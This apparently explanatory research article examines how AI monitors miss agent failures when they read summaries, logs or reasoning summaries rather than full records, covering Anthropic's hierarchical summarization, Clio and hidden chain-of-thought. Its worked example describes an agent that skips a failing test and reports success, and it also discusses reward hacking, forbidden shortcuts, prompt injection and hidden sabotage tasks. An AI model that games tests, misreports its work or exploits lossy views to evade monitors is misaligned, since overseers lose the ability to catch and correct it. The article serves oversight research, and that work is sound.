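# What overseers miss when they monitor a lossy translation of an AI agent's behavior

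## What a monitor reads and how a summary can hide a failure

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a command shell, a web browser or a file editor. Agents write software, handle email and move money, mostly with nobody watching each step. Instead, a person, or more often another AI model, reads an account of what the agent did and judges whether something went wrong. Researchers call this reader a monitor.

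A monitor rarely reads a complete account of what an agent did. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that a single attempt at a long programming or research task can produce several hundred thousand tokens (word fragments), more than many models can process at once. Most of that text has no bearing on any given failure, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out. So developers shorten it, and the monitor judges the shortened version.

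### One coding run and five ways to read it

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair the date parser in its billing software and forbids it to change the tests. The agent runs the test suite, and three of the 42 tests fail. It edits the parser and runs the suite again. Only the test that checks February 29 still fails. The agent writes in its reasoning that proper leap-year handling would take a rewrite and that skipping the test would be quicker. It edits the test file so that the suite skips that test, runs the suite a third time (41 passed, 1 skipped) and tells the user, "I fixed the date parser, and the test suite passes."

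A run is one attempt at a task, from the first instruction to the last message. Many papers call it a trajectory. A tool call is a single instruction that the agent sends to a tool. This run contains five tool calls, three to run the tests and two to make edits. The tool result is what the tool returns, such as the number of tests passed. The chain of thought is the text that the model writes before it acts or answers. Some providers withhold it and show a reasoning summary instead, which is a shorter text written by another model. The final report is the agent's own closing account. The raw record is all of this together with the instructions. The failure is called reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task.

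A view is the part or version of the raw record that the overseer reads. The view of this run could take at least five forms.

| View | What the overseer reads | What remains of the skipped test |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Instructions, reasoning, tool calls, tool results, messages | The plan, the edit and the line "1 skipped" |
| Actions only | The five tool calls with their contents | The edit to the test file, without the motive or the test counts |
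| Summary | "The agent repaired the date parser in two edits and confirmed the fix by running the tests." | Nothing |
| Log | Five lines, each with a tool name and a success or failure code | Nothing |
| Final report | "I fixed the date parser, and the test suite passes." | Nothing |

The final report is true, since the suite does pass once it skips the hard test. Its fault is omission, which means that the raw record contains something the view does not mention. If the agent had written that all 42 tests pass, the fault would be overclaiming, which means reporting more work or checking than the raw record supports. The log does not show the edit to the test file because it has no column for file names.

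### Erased failures

In a second run on the same task, the agent does write the leap-year handling, in one further edit to the parser. All 42 tests pass, and the agent ends with the same sentence. The full transcripts and the lists of actions differ between the two runs, but the summary, the log and the final report are identical. A monitor that reads only one of those three, however capable, must either flag both the honest run and the dishonest one or let both through.

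A monitor's view can be written as a function of the raw record, V = f(R). The view erases a failure when f gives the same output for a bad run and a harmless run. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) similarly describes a monitor by its view, the points in the run at which it gives a score, and how it arrives at that score. The views in that paper are always excerpts from the run. Defining the view as a function also covers summaries, which rewrite the record. In one failed run described in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), the summary included a payment of $531.00 that did not match the transactions the agent had retrieved, and the agent used the wrong figure in its final sum.

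Kim, Agichtein and colleagues (2026), in *When the Plan Changes*, constructed a clean case of several failures behind one summary. Their testbed simulates a relief operation in which a team of three agents works toward one goal until an authorized notice replaces it with another. The summary of a run holds three items: whether the team succeeded, how many required tasks it completed, and how many agents acknowledged the notice. The researchers scripted three runs that start alike. In each, one agent receives the notice at time step four and acknowledges it at step five. Then they diverge:

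- The agent that acknowledged the notice carries on with the old goal anyway.
- A teammate that never received the notice carries on with the old goal.
- An agent attempts a forbidden shortcut, and the simulator blocks it.

After that the agents only wait. All three runs produce the summary (false, 0, 1). An engineer would want to fix a different thing in each: an agent that disregards what it has read, a message that did not arrive, an agent willing to break a rule. The summary still shows that every run failed, but it hides the kind of failure. Kim and colleagues built these runs to prove that different failures can produce the same summary, so the runs don't show how often this happens. Another result from the same simulator comes closer to hiding failure completely. A scripted policy that kept trying forbidden shortcuts made 1,533 attempts over 36 episodes, and the simulator blocked every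 one. An overseer who read only the count of actual violations would have seen zero.

Outside such constructions, erasure is usually partial. A summarizer may mention the skipped test one time and omit it the next, so bad runs and harmless runs each produce a range of views, and the ranges overlap. Researchers measure a monitor by its true-positive rate, the share of bad runs it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless runs it flags. The bad runs it misses are false negatives. Because staff can follow up only so many alarms, studies often cap the false-positive rate and compare true-positive rates under that cap. Another measure, AUC, is the chance that a monitor scores a random bad run as more suspicious than a random harmless one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

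Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, calculates how much this overlap limits a monitor's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad runs it flags and the share of harmless runs it lets pass. The highest balanced accuracy any monitor can reach is ½ + ½·TV. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference, across all sets of views, between the probability that a bad run yields a view in the set and the probability that a harmless run does. TV is 0 when both kinds of run produce the same views with the same frequencies, so that no monitor beats a coin flip, and 1 when they never produce the same view, so that a perfect monitor is possible.

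One might hope to rescue a poor view with a better reader: a stronger model, a panel of models, or a second summarizer that expands on the first. A basic result of information theory, the data-processing inequality, sets the limit. Let Y stand for whether the run was harmful, and g(V) for anything that anyone later computes from the view. The mutual information I(Y; R) measures how far knowledge of R reduces uncertainty about Y, on average. Then

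I(Y; g(V)) ≤ I(Y; V) ≤ I(Y; R).

Processing can keep or lose information about the harm, but it can't add any. Once the summarizer has left out that the test was skipped, later steps can recover that fact only with evidence from outside the summary.

Xu's experiments show that even a complete transcript can be too little to reveal a failure. In the test case, a service answers one customer with another customer's data. When the wrong value looks as plausible as the right one, the transcript of the leak matches the transcript of a correct answer. The difference appears only if someone repeats the request after changing the other customer's data. Monitors that Xu told to imagine such a second run scored 50.4% on average, which is chance. With an actual second run and a rule for comparing the two, monitors reached 90.0%.

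### Why a monitor may do better with less text

The inequality describes an ideal reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates how real readers differ with the example of encrypted messages. An encrypted text contains everything in the plain text, because the ideal reader could decrypt it, but an ordinary reader can't use it until somebody decrypts it. The paper therefore defines information relative to the prediction methods available to a reader, and by this measure processing can create usable information. This is consistent with the inequality because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, a transformation adds no new information and can only make existing information more usable. A good summary may do the same for a monitor that would fail to find what matters in 300 pages of test output.

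Two things can therefore go wrong, and Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) separate them in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. Monitorability means how well a monitor can predict a property of a model's behavior from a given view of it. They use the chain of thought, Z, as the view, and the property, Y, might be whether the model's code cheats its tests. They ask how much more accurately a monitor can predict Y when it sees Z as well as the prompt, X, than when it sees X alone.

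The reasoning may lack the information a monitor needs. Even an ideal monitor gains at most √(2·I(Y; Z | X)) from reading it, where the mutual information counts only what the reasoning adds to the prompt. If it adds 0.005 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), no monitor can gain more than ten percentage points, and if it adds nothing, the gain is zero. Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily help. Anwar and colleagues prove that reasoning can be highly informative about a model's output and still contain nothing about the property the monitor is looking for. For example, a chain of thought could plan the parser edit line by line and never mention the test file.

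A monitor can also fail to extract information that is present in the text. The paper divides this failure into two errors that add together. The first, the "information gap", occurs when the monitor misjudges what the reasoning implies about the output. The name is slightly misleading, because nothing is missing from the text. The second, elicitation error, occurs when the monitor would misjudge the behavior even if it saw the output, either because of its own limits or because its instructions define the property vaguely. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate with current models, which have little ability to hide meaning in innocent-looking text.

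Experiments by Pramod and colleagues support that expectation. They tested monitors on prompt injection, in which a malicious instruction reaches the agent inside a tool result such as an email. The agent obeyed the instruction in the harmful runs and refused in the harmless ones. A monitor that read the whole conversation and judged the intent behind the tasks scored an AUC of 0.52, presumably because it reacted to the malicious text, which both kinds of run contain. The same model, given the same conversation, scored 0.985 when asked to rate only the agent's current action.

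Xu found something similar with obvious leaks, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught all of them, while nine language models averaged 60.9% balanced accuracy. Telling the models to check whether the value was the right kind for the field closed 61% of the shortfall. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all far behind those of late 2026, so the 60.9% is probably out of date. The effect of the added instruction is more likely to hold for newer models.

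Shortening the text a monitor reads can improve its results, just as asking a better question can. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) had a model with 12 billion parameters turn each run into a "ledger", a prose account of every action with its recipients, amounts and outcomes. The model wrote each ledger without knowing which rules would be checked, then checked the rules against either the ledger or the full run. The ledger gave significantly better results on four of eight sets of rules, and the researchers detected no difference on the other four. The largest gains in AUC, about 0.15, came on two sets of rules worded without tool names. The gain was 0.071 on a set of rules that combine several facts, such as a ban on emailing anyone the user had not mentioned. The researchers tested this set on SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which some agents carry out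 a hidden harmful task alongside the assigned one. With false positives capped at 10%, the model caught 60% of violations when it read ledgers. It caught 6% when it read full runs, and a model more than twice its size caught 45%.

Appending the full log of actions to the ledger lowered the reader's AUC by 0.086 on those rules and by 0.131 on another set. The reader still had everything in the ledger, so it must have failed to use information it had. Consistent with this, when the reader of full runs first had to list the relevant actions, the ledger's advantage was no longer detectable.

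The result reversed where the ledger lacked the evidence. In runs where agents operated a computer, most of the text was file contents and command outputs, and the ledgers left much of it out. Readers of the ledgers scored an AUC of 0.770, against 0.896 for readers of the full run, and this time appending the log raised the score to 0.878. Putting text back is therefore a practical way to tell the two problems apart. The auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, involves the same trade-off. It judges actions without the agent's explanations, and leaving them out improved its monitor.

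### What a clean summary proves

A lossy summary affects the reliability of an alarm and the reliability of its absence differently. Suppose that 1% of runs are harmful, and that a warning sign, such as an edit to a forbidden file, appears in 80% of harmful runs and 2% of harmless ones. A summarizer omits the sign half the time, whether or not the run was harmful. The results for 100,000 runs are as follows.

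| | Raw record | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs with a visible sign | 800 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 |
| Harmless runs with a visible sign | 1,980 of 99,000 | 990 of 99,000 |
| Chance of harm when the sign is visible | 28.8% | 28.8% |
| Chance of harm when no sign is visible | 0.21% | 0.61% |
| AUC of a monitor that looks for the sign | 0.89 | 0.695 |

A visible sign in the summary is as strong evidence of harm as it was in the raw record, because the summarizer removed signs from harmful and harmless runs in the same proportion. But a clean summary is less reassuring than a clean raw record. A clean raw record lowers the chance of harm from 1% to about 0.2%, while a clean summary lowers it only to about 0.6%. The number of harmful runs that pass as clean therefore rises from 200 to 600. An overseer who checks only the alarms would not notice this, because the alarms are half as many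 but just as reliable.

It is realistic to assume that a summary drops the sign half the time. Nagarajan and colleagues audited 611 actions that involved a recipient, an amount or a file, and checked whether the ledger recorded that detail beside the action. Prose ledgers did so in 71% of cases. Ledgers with fixed sections did so in 57% of cases when the writer had special training and in 30% when it had none. One writer without this training combined ten purchases into a single line and left out the amount that a spending rule depended on.

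The assumption that a summarizer is as likely to drop harmful details as harmless ones is more generous. Salle and colleagues studied the summaries that agents write for themselves when their working memory fills up. One of their benchmarks gives the agent three rules against cheating. The first summary lost about one of the three on average, and by the tenth about two were missing. In real sessions with users, instructions about how to work and what not to touch disappeared around six times as often as descriptions of what to build. These summaries were for the agent, but if a summary written for an overseer had the same bias, it would lose the text that makes an action a violation.

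Suppose the summarizer drops the sign from 90% of the harmful runs that contain it and half of the harmless ones that do. A clean summary now lowers the estimated chance of harm only from 1% to 0.93%, so it is hardly worth reading. A summary that shows the sign raises the estimate to only 7.5%, compared with 28.8% before.

### Questions to ask of any record

What the monitor's view leaves out depends on who writes it. A logging program drops the same fields from every run, whatever the agent does. A separate summarizing model makes less predictable mistakes. An agent that reports on its own work chooses how to describe its own shortcuts, so it seems the most likely of the three to lose more information about more harmful actions. Nagarajan and colleagues did not test agents that try to keep evidence out of the ledger, so their favorable results apply to cases where nobody is trying to mislead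 the ledger's writer.

A summary can omit something as small as a file name or as large as all of the agent's reasoning, and the omission can make a monitor miss a failure or raise a false alarm. In one customer-service benchmark, where the customer also operates tools, the ledgers often recorded an action without recording who took it. This caused most of the false alarms for a rule about phone roaming.

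An omission leaves no visible gap in a fluent paragraph, whereas a log may show an empty column. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people who checked the work of a computer-use agent. Participants missed small errors with large consequences when the display interleaved the agent's steps with summaries. A redesigned display set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully.

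A reader who suspects that a summary has left something out can check the raw record if it is still available. Otherwise, any fact the writer omitted is missing from every later check, including checks for problems nobody had thought of when the run took place. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore advise organizations to keep the raw runs after writing ledgers from them, and to leave decisions with serious consequences to a person who reads the originals.

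## Summaries of summaries in Anthropic's screening of computer use

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs a monitoring system in which staff open the original records only after two rounds of AI-written summaries have pointed to a problem. The company built it for computer use, a feature launched in October 2024 that lets Claude operate a computer by reading screenshots, clicking and typing. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described the method in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (2025). The system looks mainly for customers who misuse the agent, rather than agents that disobey their customers, but the summaries can omit facts in the same way in both cases.

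### Why classifiers were not enough

Developers usually screen AI traffic with classifiers. A classifier reads one interaction (a request to the AI model and the model's reply) and scores how harmful it looks. The developer then combines a user's scores into a measure such as the share of requests that break the rules.

Sumers and colleagues give an example of what scoring each request separately misses. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site, or may be running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Each click looks harmless on its own, so if a tester and a fraudster each make 500 such requests, every score is low and both users have a violation rate of about zero. Someone can tell them apart only by looking at the requests together and seeing, for example, that the tester keeps returning to one site while the fraudster works through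 hundreds of advertisements.

Classifiers also tend to find only the kinds of harm that developers trained them to find. There is far too much unflagged traffic for staff to search it for new kinds, and reading it raises privacy concerns.

### From screenshots to one report per user

In this method, called hierarchical summarization, a model first summarizes each interaction separately. An interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, and its summary has a few hundred, so the longest interactions shrink about a thousandfold. Each summary follows a fixed structure that covers what the user wanted, any real-world effects, and details such as the languages used. Anthropic keeps the summarizer's exact instructions secret to make it harder to attack.

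At that size, hundreds of summaries fit into a model's input at once. The model summarizes them again in a report, usually about a single user. In the report, it breaks the activity down by type, analyzes possible harms and cites representative interactions. The model's instructions define tiers of harm, with examples of each, and the tier it assigns helps determine whether a person should look at the case.

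Reviewers read the report first. If they agree that it points to a violation, they open the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Anthropic may then warn or ban the user. Because the original interactions still exist, reviewers can correct a report that makes a user look worse than the evidence supports.

The instructions also tell the summarizer to flag plainly harmful activity that the list of harms does not cover. The summarizer flagged attempts to buy precursors and components for explosives, which the list did not mention. A classifier trained on the same list might have scored those attempts as ordinary purchases.

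### What the 96% and 98% ratings measure

Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team, which enforces the company's usage rules, compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. They drew on real use and on internal red-teaming, in which staff try to misuse the system themselves. For each summary they answered two questions: whether it was accurate, with no invented content, and whether it was complete, with every important aspect of the interaction. They answered on a four-point scale:

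- "Yes" meant a fully accurate summary with all the relevant information.
- "Mostly" meant minor deficiencies.
- "Partially" meant major deficiencies.
- "No" meant that the summary was misleading or lacked critical information.

An updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the summaries. The raters scored 96% of them "Mostly" or better for accuracy and 98% for completeness.

Those are good results for such heavy compression, but they average over harmful and harmless interactions. A monitor depends on how complete the summaries of harmful interactions are, which the post does not report separately. The table uses invented numbers to show how far completeness among harmful interactions can differ from overall completeness. It assumes 10,000 interactions, 100 of them harmful, and 200 incomplete summaries, so overall completeness is always 98%.

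| How the 200 incomplete summaries are distributed | Harmful interactions with an incomplete summary | Completeness among harmful | Completeness among harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 2 of 100 | 98% | 98% |
| Mostly harmless, but many harmful | 60 of 100 | 40% | 98.6% |
| Every harmful interaction affected | 100 of 100 | 0% | 99% |

If a fraction h of the rated interactions was harmful and 2% of all summaries were incomplete, up to 2%/h of the harmful interactions could have had incomplete summaries. That limit is 4% if h is 50% and 20% if h is 10%. If h is 2% or less, every harmful interaction could have had an incomplete summary. The red-team cases probably made harmful interactions more common in the rated sample than in ordinary traffic, which would lower the limit, but the post does not give h. Red-teamers also tend to act out harms that the company has already thought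 of, so good summaries of those cases would be weaker evidence about how well the system summarizes the unforeseen harms it is also meant to catch.

The reports on whole users have no comparable score. Sumers and colleagues write that the quality of these reports is harder to measure because they contain more abstract inferences. The team checked them in the course of its work and found them "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns". It also compared the harm classifications with the reviewers' verdicts, using precision (the share of flagged users who broke the rules) and recall (the true-positive rate). The team adjusted the instructions to improve both, but the post gives no figures for either.

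Reviewers open the originals only when a report already looks bad, which limits the errors they can find by comparing the two. They will notice a report of a violation that didn't happen, and they may notice one that gives a real violation too low a tier. But if a report omits a violation, they have no reason to open the originals, and the case counts as a correct negative. To find these cases, someone would have to read the originals behind a random sample of clean reports.

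In the system's first months, the most harmful behavior Sumers and colleagues had seen, apart from that of known red-teamers, was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. That may accurately describe early 2025, when computer use was new and Claude regularly refused requests that broke the rules. How reassuring the finding is depends on how often the system missed harmful behavior, and that rate is unmeasured. Anthropic has since reported more serious misuse. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations, surveillance and biological misuse. These cases concern Claude in general and a later period, so they do not show that the early finding was wrong.

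### Patterns survive better than single details

If the ratings applied evenly to all interactions, a report built on 300 summaries would include about 12 with a serious inaccuracy and 6 with a serious omission. These errors hardly matter when the report describes a click farm, because the other summaries still show the pattern. But if a user did one harmful thing among 299 ordinary ones, the report can show it only if the summary of that interaction does.

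Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a first-round summary mentions a suspicious detail 80% of the time. A click farm with 300 interactions would produce about 240 mentions for the second round. A single purchase with a stolen card, among 300 interactions, would have an 80% chance of being mentioned once. A 1,500-word report on those interactions has an average of five words for each. If the second model includes the purchase in half the cases where a first-round summary mentions it, the reviewer reads about it 40% of the time. Even if the report looked suspicious for some other reason, a reviewer who opened ten of the 300 interactions at random would have only a 3% chance of finding the purchase.

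The calculation treats a detail as either present or absent, but summarizers also change the meaning of what they keep, usually by dropping the words that limit a statement. "The agent drafted a message to two customers who had asked for a quote" might become "the agent messages customers". A reader of the shorter version can't tell whether the agent sent anything, how many people it wrote to, or whether they had agreed to hear from it.

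Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured this tendency on scientific papers. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts and counted how often a summary broadened a claim by dropping a quantity or a limit on who was studied, turning a past result into a present-tense fact, or turning a finding into a recommendation. One trial found that either of two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" and omitted the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks.

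When summarizing medical abstracts, Llama 3.3 70B, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries by medical experts. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries.

The results for Claude were much better. None of the three Claude models tested produced summaries that differed significantly from the original abstracts. One of them was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an updated version of which wrote Anthropic's summaries. When simply told to summarize, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still introduced a broader claim in its summaries of 14 of 100 medical abstracts. The study therefore supports Anthropic's choice of summarizer, but it tested short abstracts, and a record of computer use may be a thousand times longer.

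Models may also summarize a text unfaithfully because of its content. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of short documents in the style of an institutional research report. The documents in each pair differ only in their central claim, which agrees with a model's existing knowledge in one and contradicts it in the other. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim as written, even if it separately noted disagreement. All 22 model versions summarized the contradicting documents less faithfully, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points when simply told to summarize.

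Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, faithfully summarizing 66.7% of the contradicting documents. On safety-related subjects such as health misinformation and social bias, however, it refused to summarize 46.6% of the documents and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3%. Tulu 3 70B, an open model, silently reversed the claim in 46.9%, up from 6.2% before it was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For a monitoring system, a refusal is safer than a fluent but false summary because a missing summary is easy to notice and can itself trigger a review.

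Reversals almost disappeared on more natural text. When seven models summarized 328 real posts containing health misinformation, Zahraei and colleagues found two reversals in 4,592 responses. Under the plain instruction, the models still departed from the posts in 37% to 46% of summaries. They mostly softened the claims, for example by writing that something "allegedly" happened.

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to reason before summarizing, it recast 57.5% of the contradicting safety documents as fiction, satire or hypothetical cases. This result is more worrying for monitoring, because if a summarizer did the same to a user's real plan, the reviewer would read about a harmless story.

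It is unclear how much of this carries over to records of computer use. Under the plain instruction, the effect nearly vanished on subjects where the models had no firm view, and a list of clicks and purchases seldom contradicts anything a model has learned. Zahraei and colleagues leave open whether the effect extends to agents' work. The risk is probably greatest where the record quotes offensive or dangerous text, such as messages the user had the agent send.

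Both studies tried instructing models to be accurate, with poor results. In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, the instruction roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved, broadening 8 abstracts instead of 14. In the tests by Zahraei and colleagues, it helped most models but made five of fifteen less faithful. One of the five, Gemma 3 12B, had often reported a claim and then added a disclaimer. The new instruction prohibited the model from adding its own comments, and its faithfulness on safety-related subjects fell by 26 points. Changing the training worked better. When the researchers rebuilt the preference data so that faithful summaries were preferred, one model's gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

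### Clio, which groups conversations across users

Hierarchical summarization usually looks at one user at a time, while Anthropic's other summarizing system, Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), looks for patterns across many users. A model writes a short summary of each conversation, such as what the user asked for. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries whose numbers are close together. Another model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and description. Processing 100,000 conversations this way costs about $49.

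When Anthropic uses Clio for research, it protects privacy by discarding groups with too few users or conversations. When it uses Clio to enforce its rules, it keeps the small groups, and a few authorized staff can trace results to individual accounts. In this way, the company found a network of accounts generating keywords to manipulate search engines, even though no single conversation in the network broke the rules. Clio also showed that the classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text.

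Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio finds only patterns that recur across many conversations, so it is not useful for identifying a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behavior is absent.

Their tests also provide some evidence on how well Claude summarizes harmful material. Raters checked summaries of 200 conversations, half chosen at random and half from those that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged, and judged 93% of the random ones and 98% of the flagged ones accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics left out some of the user's requests, though the model typically kept the more harmful ones. An overseer would worry most about the opposite bias, toward leaving out the harmful requests. But existing tools had already recognized a possible harm in the flagged conversations, so the 98% is only weak evidence of how well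 Claude summarizes harms that those tools miss.

Clio did less well in a larger test. Tamkin and colleagues generated two sets of about 19,500 artificial conversations, one on ordinary topics and one on concerning topics. Clio placed 94% of the ordinary conversations and 84% of the concerning ones in the right broad category. The researchers attribute the difference partly to Claude's evasiveness about harmful subjects, which also lowered the quality of the test conversations, and partly to overlap between the concerning categories.

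The most recent published check of Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, came out of a pilot in which three outside research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the system tends to exaggerate harm. The instructions for writing group titles favor clear descriptions of harmful behavior, and Claude tends to name a problem even when it is minor. For example, agreeing with a user can be labeled "uncritical sycophancy". If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation without allowing the answer "nothing", the results will show a problem in every one.

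Anthropic adds that the 2024 accuracy figures apply only to conversation topics. Nobody had validated judgments about how the model behaved, which an overseer of agents would need. Each conversation is also assigned to only one group, although about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. A brief harmful request in a long, ordinary conversation could therefore be missing from the results, even while other groups have titles that sound too alarming.

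Errors of either kind are hard to catch when researchers cannot read the conversations. As Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains, the outside groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations, where they could compare the answers with the text. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one question from the Oxford group because it strongly suspected that faulty wording had distorted them.

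The research version may lose more detail to privacy protection. Specialists at Imperial College London could not identify any user from the pilot's results, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially, which would remove more of the rare behaviors from the results. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio, found its privacy protections insufficient and disputes that the audit settled the matter.

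Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) still lists hierarchical summarization among the company's methods for monitoring computer use and possible cyberattacks, but gives no new figures on its accuracy or completeness. Across all its enforcement, Anthropic reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. Appeals can reveal users whom Anthropic banned by mistake, but not violations missing from the summaries, because users who weren't banned have no reason to appeal.

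## Reasoning summaries shown in place of the full reasoning

Reviewers at Anthropic can open the original interactions when a summary worries them, but outsiders usually can't read a commercial model's original reasoning. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google withhold the chain of thought from their customers and offer either a summary of it or nothing. Researchers who test these models for honesty, and companies that run agents on them, therefore depend on text that the provider has edited.

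### What each provider shows

The table gives the rules for developers who use the models through an API, the interface software uses to send requests to a model. The rules come from Google's September 2026 documentation and the other two companies' November 2026 documentation.

| Provider | Raw reasoning | By default | On request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not available | Nothing on recent models; a summary on Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and older models | A summary |
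| OpenAI | Not available | Nothing | A summary, in some cases only after the customer's organization has verified its identity |
| Google | Not available | Nothing | A summary |

According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, the model that did the reasoning never sees the summary. Customers pay for every token of the hidden reasoning whether or not they ask for a summary. For agents, Anthropic is also testing a setting that returns only the short progress notes some models write between tool calls, such as "Editing auth.py to add the refresh call."

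OpenAI and Google have similar rules, but a customer who asks for a summary doesn't always get one. Google's *Gemini の思考*, a Japanese version of its guide, warns developers that some thoughts, such as images, may come without a text summary. A reply in the OpenAI forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* acknowledged that the older o3 model sometimes returned none, particularly when the request included tools, as agents' requests do. By the time of that reply, OpenAI had improved the summaries for its GPT-5 models.

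Staff inside the companies can work with the full reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* tested monitors on the complete reasoning of the company's own models. In almost every setting, those monitors did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. The paper compared other developers' models only if they gave full access to their reasoning: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small DeepSeek model and Kimi K2 Thinking.

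Surveys of these rules can be wrong. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) lists what seven providers showed in March 2026, and describes the output of Claude Opus 4's API as "raw reasoning". But an October 2025 version of Anthropic's guide *Extended thinking* lists only summaries for Claude 4 models, as does *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which also offers Claude. Both documents list the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model that returns its full reasoning. The mistake is easy to make because Anthropic's API returns summaries in a field named "thinking". A researcher who relied on the survey would mistake Claude Opus 4's summaries for its full reasoning.

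The 2025 guide also invited customers who needed the full reasoning "in rare cases" to contact the sales team. Anthropic's current section on summaries doesn't include this offer. According to Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral return raw reasoning, so outsiders who need it can study those models instead.

### Why providers hide the reasoning

One reason developers hide a model's full reasoning is to stop competitors from copying the model. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, and reasoning is especially useful for this because it contains the intermediate steps as well as the answer. OpenAI cited competitive advantage when it hid the reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024. Willison objected in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that developers would no longer see how the model had handled their prompts. OpenAI's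 current guide describes some of its restrictions on reusing hidden reasoning as safeguards against distillation. Anthropic's guide mentions only "preventing misuse", and Google's gives no reason.

Another reason is that reasoning can contain sensitive material. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) mention users' private data, passwords and details of how a model decides what to refuse. They also found that the reasoning sometimes contained hazardous information even when the model refused the request in its visible answer.

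This second reason conflicts with outside oversight. An overseer would want to know that a model had worked out a dangerous procedure before refusing to share it, but the provider has good reason not to publish the reasoning that contains the procedure. A summarizer that worked as intended would therefore remove some of the evidence the overseer wants.

Summaries also make reasoning easier to read. Chen and colleagues asked nine experienced users to find the errors in raw reasoning. Many found it too long and repetitive, and its self-corrections made it hard for them to connect premises with conclusions. They wanted a shorter text that highlighted assumptions and turning points. A summary that kept those would also help an overseer.

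### Comparing summaries with the hidden reasoning

Panfilov and colleagues had reconstructed hidden reasoning from several commercial models, so they could check what the summaries keep. On programming problems, the Claude models' reasoning was about five times as long as the summary. This compression is much milder than the thousandfold reduction in Anthropic's screening of computer use, and it leaves room for the main steps of an argument.

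To compare the content, the researchers used problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. They kept only reconstructions within 5% of the length the provider reported. This left 18 pieces of reasoning by Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 by GPT-5.6 Sol, each on a different problem. AI tools picked out suspicious cases, and the researchers also read every pair of reasoning and summary.

In 9 of the 18 Opus cases, the model stated the answer before deriving it. The competition was more than a year old, so the model had probably seen many of the answers in training. In eight of the nine, the summary also made clear that the answer came first. In the ninth, a geometry problem, Opus wrote "The answer is 293" and then "Let me verify by computing", but the summary changed the second sentence to "Let me set up coordinates". The rest of the calculation was the same, but a reader could mistake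 it for the source of the answer instead of a check on it. The summary still opened with the answer, so an attentive reader might have guessed the original order.

Another summary presented a guess as fact. Opus needed the area of a region to compute a final number. It recalled that the final number was 510 and wondered whether the area was 225√3/2, with a question mark. It then dropped the guess, calculated the area properly and got 507√3, which does lead to 510. The summary stated the abandoned value without the question mark and gave the correct one two sentences later. A reader would see two different areas, with no sign that the first was only a guess.

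The worst summary came from GPT-5.6 Sol, on a problem about pairing 12 letters at random. The model counted 1,920 favorable pairings out of 10,395, simplified the fraction to 128/693, rechecked its count, and ended with a few remarks on how to format the reply. The summary covered only those remarks, describing a plan to be "clear and straightforward for the user". Someone who read it would think the model had barely started on the problem.

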